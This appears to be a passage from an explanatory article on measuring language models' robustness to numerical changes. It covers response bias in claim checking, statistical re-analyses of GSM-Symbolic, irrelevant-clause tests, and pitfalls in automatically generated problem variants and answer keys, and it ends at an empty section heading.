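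Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning rejected 95.3% of the wrong approximations but accepted only 60.7% of the correct ones. This gives a c of +0.70, a strong lean towards False. The same result could equally come from a stricter threshold for "about" than the answer key uses, and d′ and c can't distinguish a lean from a stricter threshold. An evaluator would need to ask people how much error "about" allows in each context, or vary the size of the error and find where the model starts answering False.

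### Flipping in one direction only

A model that always answered False would get every flipped claim in *NumPert* right and every unedited true claim wrong. Its score on the published measure would be a gain of 100 points, the best possible result. The separate results for true claims would reveal the failure, but a reader who looked only at the results for flipped claims would miss it.

Real models may have a milder form of this lean. The system prompt in *NumPert* tells the model that it is "a professional fact checker", and fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a model judged claims from written explanations in which the researchers had masked the words that gave away the verdict. It correctly judged 73.4% of refuted claims and 17.2% of supported ones. The paper suggests that the model defaults to assuming that claims under scrutiny tend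 to be false. This would account for only part of the gap, since words such as "hoax" remained in the explanations of refuted claims.

The wording of a question can also produce a lean towards one answer. Dong and colleagues asked some of their questions in reverse, for example whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "No" became the answer in favor of using it. Four of the 16 models they tested this way had a strong bias towards the word "No" and little bias against using the tool. A similar check for numerical claims would be to ask both whether a claim is true and whether it is false.

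Pairing flipped statements with matched true versions removes most of the advantage of always answering False, as long as the score combines the two, as d′ and the share of pairs answered correctly do. *NumPert* has matched true versions for numerals, approximations and ranges, but not for masked figures, minus signs or random replacements.

If false claims were also flipped to true, an edited claim could have either label, but correcting one number isn't always enough to make a false claim true. Writing new true claims is easier, though it can introduce clues to the label. *M4FC* (2025), a dataset of fact-checked claims about images, has a version that replaces some of the false claims with automatically generated true ones. The generated claims average 109 characters, compared with 77 for the real claims, and typically contain more names. A model could do well on that version partly by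 noticing which claims are long.

An evaluator can instead edit the evidence and leave the wording of the claim unchanged. The statement that *Hulk* made a profit of $120.9 million is false, but it becomes true if the evaluator changes the box office figure in the table to $257.9 million. In the edited tables that Akhtar and colleagues used, some true statements became false and some false ones became true. One drawback is that the edited table may contradict what the model learned about the film in training. A model that answers False might then be relying on that training instead of misreading the number.

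## Do models still solve word problems when the numbers change?

Response bias matters much less with word problems, because a model that repeats one answer scores close to zero. But a model that solves a problem and then fails a variant may have memorized the original, or it may have chosen the wrong operations or made an arithmetic error on the variant. GSM-Symbolic is the best-known study of such failures, and researchers have disputed its results since 2024.

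### The original study

Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the 5,000 variants from their 100 GSM8K templates into 50 test sets, each with one variant of every problem. This let them compare each model's 50 scores with its score on the 100 original problems. They tested 25 models and began each prompt with eight solved problems.

One template is about a child's toys. In the original, the child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total number of toys to 62, so the tube must hold 14 balls. In one variant, the numbers are 71, 47 and 30, the total is 238 and the answer is 90.

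The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants (average) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | −11.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | −3.3 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |

Scores fell for 22 of the 25 models. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models rely more on "sophisticated pattern matching" than on logical reasoning. They based this on these results and on a test that added irrelevant clauses, described at the end of this section.

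Two of the largest changes in the paper are probably mistakes. It lists Gemma-7b as falling from 50.0% to 25.6% and Llama3-8b as rising from 61.0% to 74.6%. Both are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, yet their scores and standard deviations on the variants are identical to those of the instruction-trained versions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the two base models and got 47.7% and 47.4% on the variants. They suggest that differences from the original study come from model versions or prompt details, but for these two models it seems likelier that the instruction-trained versions' scores were copied into the base models' rows.

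### How much of the drop could be chance?

An early critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), tested each model's change in accuracy separately. Only four of the 25 changes were statistically significant, three drops and one gain. Two of the four were the doubtful results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, and the other two were for Phi-2 and one Mistral model.

According to the critique, the variation between the 50 sets is also unsurprising. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each of 100 independent questions right, its scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The reported standard deviation for Gemma2-9b was 2.99 points, which is less than this simple calculation predicts.

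Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different test. They compared the 50 scores on variants with the score on the originals and found significant differences for most models. That test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from 100 questions asked once each. At 80% accuracy, its standard error is 4 points, which is as large as some of the drops.

In a later version of the paper, they accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a grade-school problem should get it right whatever names it uses, so the solver's results shouldn't behave like random draws. Gemma2-9b did fail some renamed versions of problems it had solved, so their point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that average accuracy falls when the numbers change.

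The test's second weakness is that its 5,000 variants aren't independent observations, because they come from only 100 problems. If a model fails one variant of the toy problem because it doesn't subtract the other toys from the total, it will probably fail the other 49 for the same reason. Counting these as 50 separate failures exaggerates the evidence. When Długosz and colleagues tested gemma-2-27b-it, it got the original and all 50 variants right, or all of them wrong, on 56 of the 100 templates. Extra variants of those problems added almost no information, so a more precise result would require more problems.

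### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 of the original models, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. They analyzed each model's answers with a mixed-effects logistic model, a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. In the usual shorthand, it is

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id).

Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and Id identifies the template. Written out, the formula is

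log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + u,

where p is the probability of a right answer. The term u is the random intercept, written (1|Id) in the shorthand. It takes a different value for each template, higher for easy problems and lower for hard ones. With difficulty accounted for in this way, β₁ measures how much the odds of a right answer change between an original and its own variants.

Researchers usually convert β₁ into an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. For gemma-2-9b the ratio was 0.43. If the model had a 75% chance of solving an original problem (odds of 3 to 1), it would have about a 56% chance of solving a variant (odds of about 1.3 to 1). Its overall accuracy fell much less, from 69.0% to 61.1%, because many problems were so easy or so hard for it that new numbers made little difference.

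The researchers used bootstrapping to test how much each result depended on the choice of problems. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some came up several times and others not at all. Each time they drew a template, they included all its answers. They fitted the model to this new collection and repeated the process 2,000 times. If nearly all the estimates of β₁ were below zero, the drop probably didn't depend on a few unusual problems.

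Accuracy fell significantly for eight of the 20 models and rose significantly for none. Phi-2's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, while the other seven lost between 6.9 and 8.5 percentage points. Twenty tests at the 5% level will produce about one false positive on average even if nothing has changed. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

The test could detect only large drops, so the 12 other results are not evidence that those models are robust. The smallest significant drop was 6.88 points, and a drop of 7.08 points for Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct was not significant. The test would usually have missed a real drop of three or four points.

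Taken together, the results suggest a decline. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. This is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, because the models all answered the same 100 original problems and many are closely related. If the original problems happened to have easy numbers, every model would appear to decline. The ICLR Blogposts analysis tried to reduce the problem of related models by taking one from each of seven families. It found weak evidence of a general decline in the original scores (one-sided p-values of 0.023 and 0.039 for two selections of models).

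The re-evaluation doesn't cover stronger models. All 20 models it tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and Długosz and colleagues left out the four OpenAI models because of cost and practicality. In the original study, two of those four, GPT-4o and o1-mini, showed no meaningful drop in accuracy.

### The variants have larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to keep the numbers close in size to the originals, but had to widen some ranges to get enough variants. The template for the toy problem, for example, draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original values of 62 and 14.

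Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of problems and found that they tend to be larger in the variants. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic was 0.12, which means that the two cumulative distributions differ by 12 percentage points where they are furthest apart. Długosz and colleagues report p < 0.001, but this test treats every number as independent, although thousands of them come from the same 100 templates. The shift itself is not in doubt, since Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported more three-digit answers among the variants.

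To separate the effect of size, Długosz and colleagues gave each problem a number load, γ, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy problem has a load of about 5.1 and the variant with 238 toys about 7.4. They then added γ to the statistical model:

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1|Id).

Four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant. The odds ratios for those four models show that this is sometimes a small change.

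| Model | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Number size accounts for about half of the effect on Phi-3.5-mini (measured by β₁), but less than a fifth for gemma-2b, whose p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. Among the other four models, the ratio for phi-2 rose from 0.23 to 0.31 and the ratios for the other three hardly changed. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the effect for some models and apparently none of it for others. This measure of number size is crude, since it ignores decimals, numbers written as words and the kind of calculation required.

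The ICLR Blogposts analysis supports the same conclusion with a different check. It estimated how often two models would get all three sums in the toy problem right, based on their accuracy at plain addition. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. For Llama3-8b-Instruct, the estimates were 98.2% and 99.0%.

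Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic couldn't explain much of the drop in accuracy, because 98.3% of the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote for the variants were correct, compared with 98.9% for GSM8K. But small differences add up over several steps. At those rates, all the calculations in a four-step problem would be correct 93.4% of the time for the variants and 95.7% for GSM8K. That gap is about 2 points, compared with the model's reported drop of 7.9 points.

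### Asking for code

If accuracy drops because the models make arithmetic errors, having a computer do the calculations should prevent the drop. Długosz and colleagues therefore asked the eight models with significant drops to write a short Python program for each problem, and ran the programs to get the answers. They tried two versions of this prompt, plus two prompts that kept ordinary language but changed the wording or layout of the example solutions. The table gives three of the models' accuracy on the original problems and on the variants.

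| Prompt | phi-2 | Mathstral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60.0% → 39.7% | 82.0% → 75.1% | 55.0% → 47.4% |
| Reworded solutions | 45.0% → 37.0% | 73.0% → 68.7% | 21.0% → 16.6% |
| Solutions with headings | 63.0% → 46.0% | 78.0% → 77.7% | 16.0% → 13.2% |
| Code | 63.0% → 66.6% | 75.0% → 78.9% | 48.0% → 55.1% |
| Code with headings | 66.0% → 63.8% | 78.0% → 79.6% | 49.0% → 49.9% |

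Only Phi-3.5-mini still had a significant drop with the first code prompt, and it was barely significant (p = 0.0495). No model had a significant drop with the second. Number size no longer predicted errors with either prompt.

Phi-2 provides the clearest evidence that arithmetic caused the drop in accuracy. Its drop remained after both changes of wording and disappeared only when Python did the calculations. The evidence is weaker for the other models, because five of the eight had no significant drop with any of the four new prompts, including the two that gave no help with arithmetic. Mathstral's drop nearly disappeared when only headings were added to the example solutions.

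Długosz and colleagues suggest that some models depend on the familiar wording of the original prompt. The smaller drops in the second test could also be due to selection, because the researchers retested only the models that had shown large drops, and some of those drops were probably large partly by luck. The results for Llama-3-8B in ordinary language mean little, because the new prompts often made it return an empty answer.

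### Errors of logic and errors of calculation

Both sides of this dispute agree that a slip in arithmetic is not a failure of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test logic and thought they had kept the arithmetic easy, but their critics think it was still too hard. Whether such a slip counts as a failure depends partly on what is being tested. Numeracy includes calculation, so a model that sets up the toy problem correctly but adds 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148 has still failed a test of numeracy.

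Two studies from 2025 classified each error by reading the model's working. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) built GSM-Ranges from 100 GSM8K problems with one- and two-digit numbers. They replaced the numbers at six levels, from numbers with as many digits as the originals (level 1) to numbers between 1 million and 10 million (level 6). In one level 6 problem, a dance teacher gives 3,124,213 classes every weekday. When a problem involved multiplication, they enlarged only one side of it to keep the answers manageable.

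When a model's answer was wrong, GPT-4o translated the model's working into Python. If the program gave the right answer, the model's plan must have been sound, and the mistake was a non-logical error, such as a wrong sum or a miscopied number. If the program's answer was still wrong, the error was logical. The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of the numbers in the problem but not the problem itself, because it tended to repair faulty logic when it could read the question. They checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

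| Model | Logical errors, level 1 → level 6 | Non-logical errors, level 1 → level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% → 38.5% | 3.6% → 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% → 19.4% | 1.9% → 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% → 17.3% | 0.5% → 38.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% → 9.9% | 0.4% → 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% → 5.3% | 0.1% → 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 4% | 0% → 0% |

Most of the added errors were in calculation, but logical errors also increased in every model except GPT-4o and o3-mini (which answered only 100 problems per level). This is surprising because the problem requires the same plan whatever the size of the numbers. Misclassification was far too rare in the check to explain Gemma's 14-point increase. The researchers suspect that large numbers are unfamiliar from training. Alternatively, a wrong intermediate result, such as a negative number of toys, might lead the model to change a good plan.

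The smaller models could still plan a solution when the numbers were large, but they were less likely to do so on any one attempt. When the researchers took a single answer from Gemma 2 2B for each of 100 problems, it had the right logic for 74 at level 1 and 59 at level 6. When they took 48 answers to each problem, at least one had the right logic for 92 problems at level 1 and 94 at level 6.

Shrestha and colleagues also found that models could often solve a sum presented on its own after getting it wrong in a word problem. They conclude that the story makes the arithmetic harder. That may be true, but they retested only sums that the models had already failed, so some improvement was likely anyway.

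Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, worked on a larger scale, with 250 templates and 2,000 variants of each. Half of the variants use numbers from 1 to 99, and the other half use numbers from 1 to 9,999. To classify errors, they had a language model rewrite each solution with letters in place of numbers, then used a program to compare the result with the correct formula. If the formula was right but the answer was wrong, they counted it as a calculation error. The table gives the averages for six models.

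| Share of all answers | Originals | Numbers 1–99 | Numbers 1–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 3.3% | 17.9% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning errors | 9.9% | 14.1% | 19.2% |

The strongest of the six, Llama-3.1-70b-Instruct, solved 97.2% of the original problems, 88.8% of the easier variants and 52.1% of the harder ones. Calculation errors account for most of that drop.

The increase in reasoning errors is less certain, because the rewriting step succeeded only about 90% of the time in a preliminary check. If every failed rewrite of a calculation error counted as a reasoning error, this alone would produce about half of the increase between the first and last columns. Reasoning errors could also be undercounted, because the language model that did the rewriting could read the question and may have corrected bad logic. Shrestha and colleagues withheld the question to avoid this.

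The drop on the easier variants also doesn't show what happens when numbers change but stay the same size. Yang and colleagues describe the range from 1 to 99 as similar to GSM8K's, but small numbers are much more common in GSM8K than in an even draw from that range, where only one number in eleven has a single digit. The original problems also come from GSM8K's training portion, which developers are free to train on. Llama-3-8b-Instruct solved 88.0% of them, compared with 76.0% of the full test set in the GSM-Symbolic study. The two studies used different prompts, but earlier exposure to the problems may have raised the model's score on the originals.

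### Adding an irrelevant clause

The largest drops in accuracy in the GSM-Symbolic study came from a test called GSM-NoOp, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark to each problem that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

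GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found a significant drop for all 25 models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as strong evidence of pattern matching, since problems in training data rarely contain useless information. They then put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, in the prompt, and Llama-3-8B did no better. The critics pointed out that this result counts against pattern matching, because a model good at copying a pattern could have followed the eight solutions and ignored the new clause.

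A reasonable reader might consider some of the added clauses relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original GSM-NoOp problems were never released, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

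In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", so a careful solver might well adjust the total. In a clause that passed, four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which can't change the number of children.

The experiment gives good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop in its own data, but GPT-5.5's review may have made the remaining problems too easy. Other strong models probably also recognize the clauses that GPT-5.5 recognizes as irrelevant, so the review could have removed misleading but unambiguous clauses along with the ambiguous ones. A second review, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% in the first, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. However, the two reviewers often disagreed, and no people checked the clauses.

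Some of the original failures are also hard to defend as reasonable readings. One problem lists the current prices of school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much Liam should pay now. The total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off the erasers, the notebooks and the paper and answered $261.90. Without the original problems, nobody outside the study can count how many errors were like this one and how many came from clauses that would also have confused people.

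## Can edited problems be generated automatically without wrong answer keys?

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 100 templates by hand for GSM-Symbolic. That is too few to detect small drops in accuracy, so several groups have used language models to convert more problems into templates. However, an automatic edit can leave a variant with the wrong answer in its key, so that a correct solution counts as an error.

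### A pipeline that calculates its own keys

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that needs no human annotators. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, handles the work that requires reading, and ordinary code checks its output after each step. In the paper's worked example, taken from GSM8K, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer is the total, 72.

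The model first writes a formula with named quantities, here april + april / divisor, where april is 48 and divisor is 2. The code puts these numbers into the formula and discards the problem unless the result matches the known answer. Here, 48 + 48/2 = 72, which matches. The model then lists constraints on each quantity, such as whether it may change and whether it must be a whole number. It proposes new values within those constraints, here 30 and 5. The code calculates the new answer from the formula, 30 + 30/5 = 36, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic.

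Changing the text is harder, because the divisor appears in the story only as "half as many", which in this example has to become "a fifth as many". The model returns a list of exact phrases from the original with a replacement for each, and the code substitutes them and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If the model instead wrote that Natalia sold 5 clips in May, the correct answer would be 35, but the answer key would still be 36.

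A quantity can also appear twice in a problem. In one, chairs have "a capacity of two people each", and later the rest "each had two people". Editing only the first phrase would leave a text that no longer matches its answer key.

Finally, an automatic audit rejects variants if a new number is missing from the text, an old one remains or the wording looks malformed. It can miss errors, as in one variant that describes tables that each need "$3 place settings ($12 each to rent)". The answer key is right if the reader ignores the first dollar sign.

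### The published drops

Barker and colleagues made variants only of problems that GPT-OSS had solved. Their pipeline kept 732 of the 1,885 such problems from GSM8K (39%) and 1,597 of the 1,700 from MAWPS (94%), whose problems are shorter and more uniform. They then tested three models on the variants.

| Model | Dataset | Full sample of originals | Variants | Published drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
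| GPT-OSS | GSM8K | 94.25% | 87.84% | 12.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GSM8K | 82.95% | 80.60% | 19.40 |
| Gemma4 (31B) | GSM8K | 81.35% | 74.18% | 25.82 |
| GPT-OSS | MAWPS | 95.94% | 98.81% | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | MAWPS | 88.43% | 96.62% | 3.38 |
| Gemma4 (31B) | MAWPS | 94.47% | 98.25% | 1.75 |

The published drop is 100% minus the accuracy on the variants. GPT-OSS scored 100% on the selected originals, but the other two models failed some of them, so the published figures overstate how much their accuracy fell.

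The published counts allow a rough correction. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original GSM8K problems and GPT-OSS failed 115, so Gemma4 must have solved between 1,512 and 1,627 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved, or 80% to 86%. If the 732 problems in the final set are typical of the 1,885, Gemma4's accuracy fell by about 6 to 12 points instead of 25.82. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a drop of about 1 to 7 points instead of 19.40.

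However, the 732 may not be typical. The pipeline probably failed more often on long and complicated problems. If so, the models would have done better on the originals that remained than on the full sample, and the true drops would be larger than these estimates. Barker and colleagues could check this, since every model answered the full sample, but they report only overall scores.

The published drop for DeepSeek-R1 on MAWPS is impossible. The model solved 1,567 original problems in total, so it solved at most 1,567 of the 1,597 that were turned into variants. It solved 1,543 of the variants, so its accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. If the 1,597 problems are typical of those that GPT-OSS solved, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points.

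A rise is plausible because the selection removes faulty originals. If a problem has a wrong answer key or unclear wording, GPT-OSS is unlikely to give the expected answer, and without that answer the problem doesn't become a variant. The problem still lowers DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the full sample.

### Regression to the mean

Even for GPT-OSS, 100% is too high a starting point, because a model that solves a problem once may have been lucky. Due to regression to the mean, cases selected for a good result usually do worse when measured again, even if nothing has changed.

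Suppose a model always solves 90 of 100 problems and has an even chance of solving each of the other ten. On average it gets 95 right. If an evaluator keeps only those 95 and asks them again, the model should get about 92.5 right, or 97.4%. Its accuracy appears to have dropped 2.6 points from 100%, although the problems are the same.

More generally, let μ be the average chance of solving a problem and σ² the variance of that chance from problem to problem. If the two attempts are independent, the expected accuracy on a second attempt at the solved problems is

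μ + σ²/μ.

This equals 100% only if the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. It can't be lower than μ, which is its value when all the problems are equally hard for the model. GPT-OSS solved 94.25% of the GSM8K sample. If the 732 problems are typical, luck could therefore account for at most about 5.75 points of its 12.16-point drop. At least 6 points need another explanation, such as harder numbers or wrong answer keys.

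The missing control is to ask all three models the same 732 originals again, under the same conditions as the variants and preferably several times. Models set to always give the same answer to the same text would just repeat their lucky answers. For those models, it would be better to make variants of unsolved problems too, and compare accuracy on all the originals with accuracy on all the variants.

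Another precaution is to keep the data used for selection out of the results. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which studies what changes when users move to a new version of a commercial model, screened 11 benchmarks by asking three models 30 questions from each, ten times per question. It used these answers only to choose benchmarks and left them out of the main analysis.

Similar effects can make strong models look fragile. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems from three benchmarks without changing the answers. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the original GSM8K problems but only 38.2% in every wording. Across 24 model-benchmark pairs, the net loss from rewording rose almost linearly with original accuracy (r = 0.98). The researchers conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording.

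But a model that starts at 93.4% accuracy can lose many more right answers than it can gain. More rewordings also give it more chances to fail. If Phi-4 had an independent 6.6% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings, the average number in the study, it would fail at least one for about 75% of problems. Some kinds of rewording caused more errors than others, so the errors weren't purely random, but random errors would produce much of the pattern.

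*Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in a comparison of related models. Accuracy could only fall on questions that a model almost always answered correctly and only rise on those it almost always missed. Regression didn't fully explain the changes there either, because the subjects in which accuracy fell differed between model families.

### Wrong keys and unfinished answers

Wrong answer keys may explain some of the remaining drop. Barker and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks and acknowledge that subtle errors may remain, but they don't estimate how many of the 732 keys are wrong. GPT-OSS matched 87.84% of the keys, so probably no more than about 12% are wrong, but even 4% would account for a third of its drop.

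GPT-OSS also has an advantage over the other two models because it wrote the formulas and the edits. If it misreads a problem the same way when writing the formula and answering the variant, its wrong answer matches the wrong key and is scored as correct. Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 would be marked wrong if they answered that variant correctly.

Long outputs from reasoning models are another source of error. Barker and colleagues note that these may be cut off or hard to parse, in which case they count as failures. The reported times also suggest that conditions changed between the two tests. GPT-OSS took about 25 seconds per original MAWPS problem but 8 seconds per variant. The pipeline kept 94% of those problems, so a selection of easier ones is unlikely to explain the threefold difference. The second test may have used different hardware or a different limit on answer length, which is one more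 reason to rerun the original problems.

### Writing the programs by hand

Before these automatic methods, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) converted 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into code by hand for *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. Seven people did most of the work. Each problem became three functions, one to draw new inputs, one to write the question and one to calculate the answer. One problem asks for the chance that the two E's in a random arrangement of SIXTEEN are not next to each other. For any word of n letters with two E's, the answer is (n − 2)/n, which is 5/7 for SIXTEEN, so the program can produce a correct key for each new word.

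The conversion also exposed wrong answer keys in MATH itself. The key for √(3x + 6) = x + 2 gives only x = 1, but x = −2 is also a solution. GSM8K-Platinum corrects such errors in GSM8K, but a pipeline that starts from an uncorrected dataset may discard correct formulas because they don't reproduce a wrong answer.

Srivastava and colleagues chose the 2,060 problems to cover everything that 13 models had solved. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved the original and three new versions. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals but got credit for only 541, a relative drop of 58.35%. Srivastava and colleagues call this drop the reasoning gap. The largest gap among the models tested was 80.31%.

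This measure also starts from problems the model has solved, and it requires the model to solve three further versions of each. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version, including the original, would show a gap of 49% (1 − 0.8³). In practice, the gap was already close to its final size with only one further version, so the number of versions mattered little. But luck may still have been important, because GPT-4 solved only 26% of MATH in this test, and a model that fails most problems may owe many of its successes to chance.

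Handwritten programs can also produce bad problems. One MATH problem has two spinners, one with four sections and one with five, and asks for the probability that the product of the two results is a two-digit even number. The program that generates new versions can change "two-digit" to as many as ten digits, and it can give the first spinner more than four labels while the text still says "four equal sections". GPT-4 solved the original but answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues took this to mean that its first answer was spurious, but refusing to answer would be reasonable for some of the versions this program can generate.

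### Letting a model write the programs

In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to generate edited problems. It wrote a program to solve each original problem, proposed five new sets of numbers and rewrote the question for each set. The researchers kept a program only if it ran and reproduced the known answer, which left 1,121 of 2,000 GSM8K problems and 268 of 1,000 MATH problems. Three experts then checked 100 cases from each dataset and found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH, mostly because a quantity that should be positive had become negative or because the program didn't capture the reasoning.

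GPT-4o's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell after the edits from 93.73% to 75.68% on the GSM8K problems and from 84.34% to 50.76% on the MATH problems. Yu and colleagues argue that the faulty keys don't affect their overall conclusion, because these scores are well below the 92% and 83% that a perfect solver could expect with those keys. Accuracy would still have fallen if every key had been correct, but wrong keys could account for up to about half of each drop.

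They also report accuracy on variants of only the problems the model had solved. With this restriction, GPT-4o's drop grows from 18.1 to 20.5 points on GSM8K and from 33.6 to 44.4 on MATH.

Some scores on the original problems look wrong too. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got 54.75% of the original GSM8K problems right, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, got 88.26%. The most likely reason is that the scoring software failed to find many of GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

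### Why reproducing the known answer is not enough

All of these automatic methods check a formula against the original answer. The check is necessary, but a wrong formula can pass it because it uses only one set of numbers. In the problem about Natalia, the formula april + 24 gives the correct answer of 72 when april is 48. When april is 30, it gives 54, but the correct total is 45 if she still sells half as many in May.

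Errors like this are common enough to matter. For *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a solution function for each GSM8K test problem, retrying until the function reproduced the known answer. Experts still had to correct 15% of the functions. They also found seven wrong answer keys in the original test set.

The ranges for new numbers needed even more work, and reviewers changed about 60% of them. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. The model allowed any whole number of blue bolts from 1 to 100, but an odd number would give a fractional number of white bolts, so a reviewer restricted the range to even numbers.

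Even with a correct answer key, an edited problem can be harder than the original, which makes the comparison unfair. In one original problem, Marisa gets $5 a day, buys four lollipops a day at 25 cents each and saves the rest, so she has $20 after five days. In the variant from Qian and colleagues, she gets $68 a day, buys five lollipops a day at 52 cents each and has $4,970.40 after 76 days. That answer is correct, but the arithmetic is much harder. The same is true of some GSM-Symbolic variants, in which Długosz and colleagues found larger numbers than in the originals.

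Adding more automatic tests doesn't necessarily prevent wrong answer keys. In *Executable Functional Abstractions*, Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) had a model write programs for MATH problems and applied five tests. A program had to contain the required functions, run without errors, produce varied problems, give consistent answers and reproduce the original answer. They print five example programs as having passed, but at least three of these can still produce wrong keys.

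One of the three involves finding the probability that x is less than y for a random point (x, y) in a rectangle 3 units long and 2 units high. The region where x is less than y is a triangle with an area of ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, so the answer is 2/6, or one third. The program varies the rectangle but always uses 2 as the area of that region. For a rectangle 4 units long and 5 high, it gives 2/20 = 0.1. The correct probability is 0.6, because x is less than y in 12 of the 20 square units.

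Wrong answer keys are especially harmful when researchers search for hard variants. Khan and colleagues generated 50 variants of each of 40 problems that GPT-4o had solved, and looked for any that it got wrong. A program with a faulty formula would appear to produce such variants immediately, because GPT-4o's correct answers would be marked wrong.

The main differences between the methods are in who does the work and how much anyone knows about the errors that remain.

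| Source | Problems converted | Human work | Known errors or weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | 100 from GSM8K | Templates written by hand | Larger numbers than in the originals |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 2,060 of 5,000 from MATH | Programs written by hand | Some oversized numbers |
| Qian and colleagues | GSM8K test set | Review of functions and ranges | 15% of functions needed correction |
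| Yu and colleagues | 1,121 of 2,000 from GSM8K, 268 of 1,000 from MATH | Check of 200 cases | Errors in 8% (GSM8K) and 17% (MATH) of cases checked |
| Barker and colleagues | 732 of 1,885 from GSM8K, 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS | No systematic check | Error rate unknown |

### Finding the wrong keys that remain

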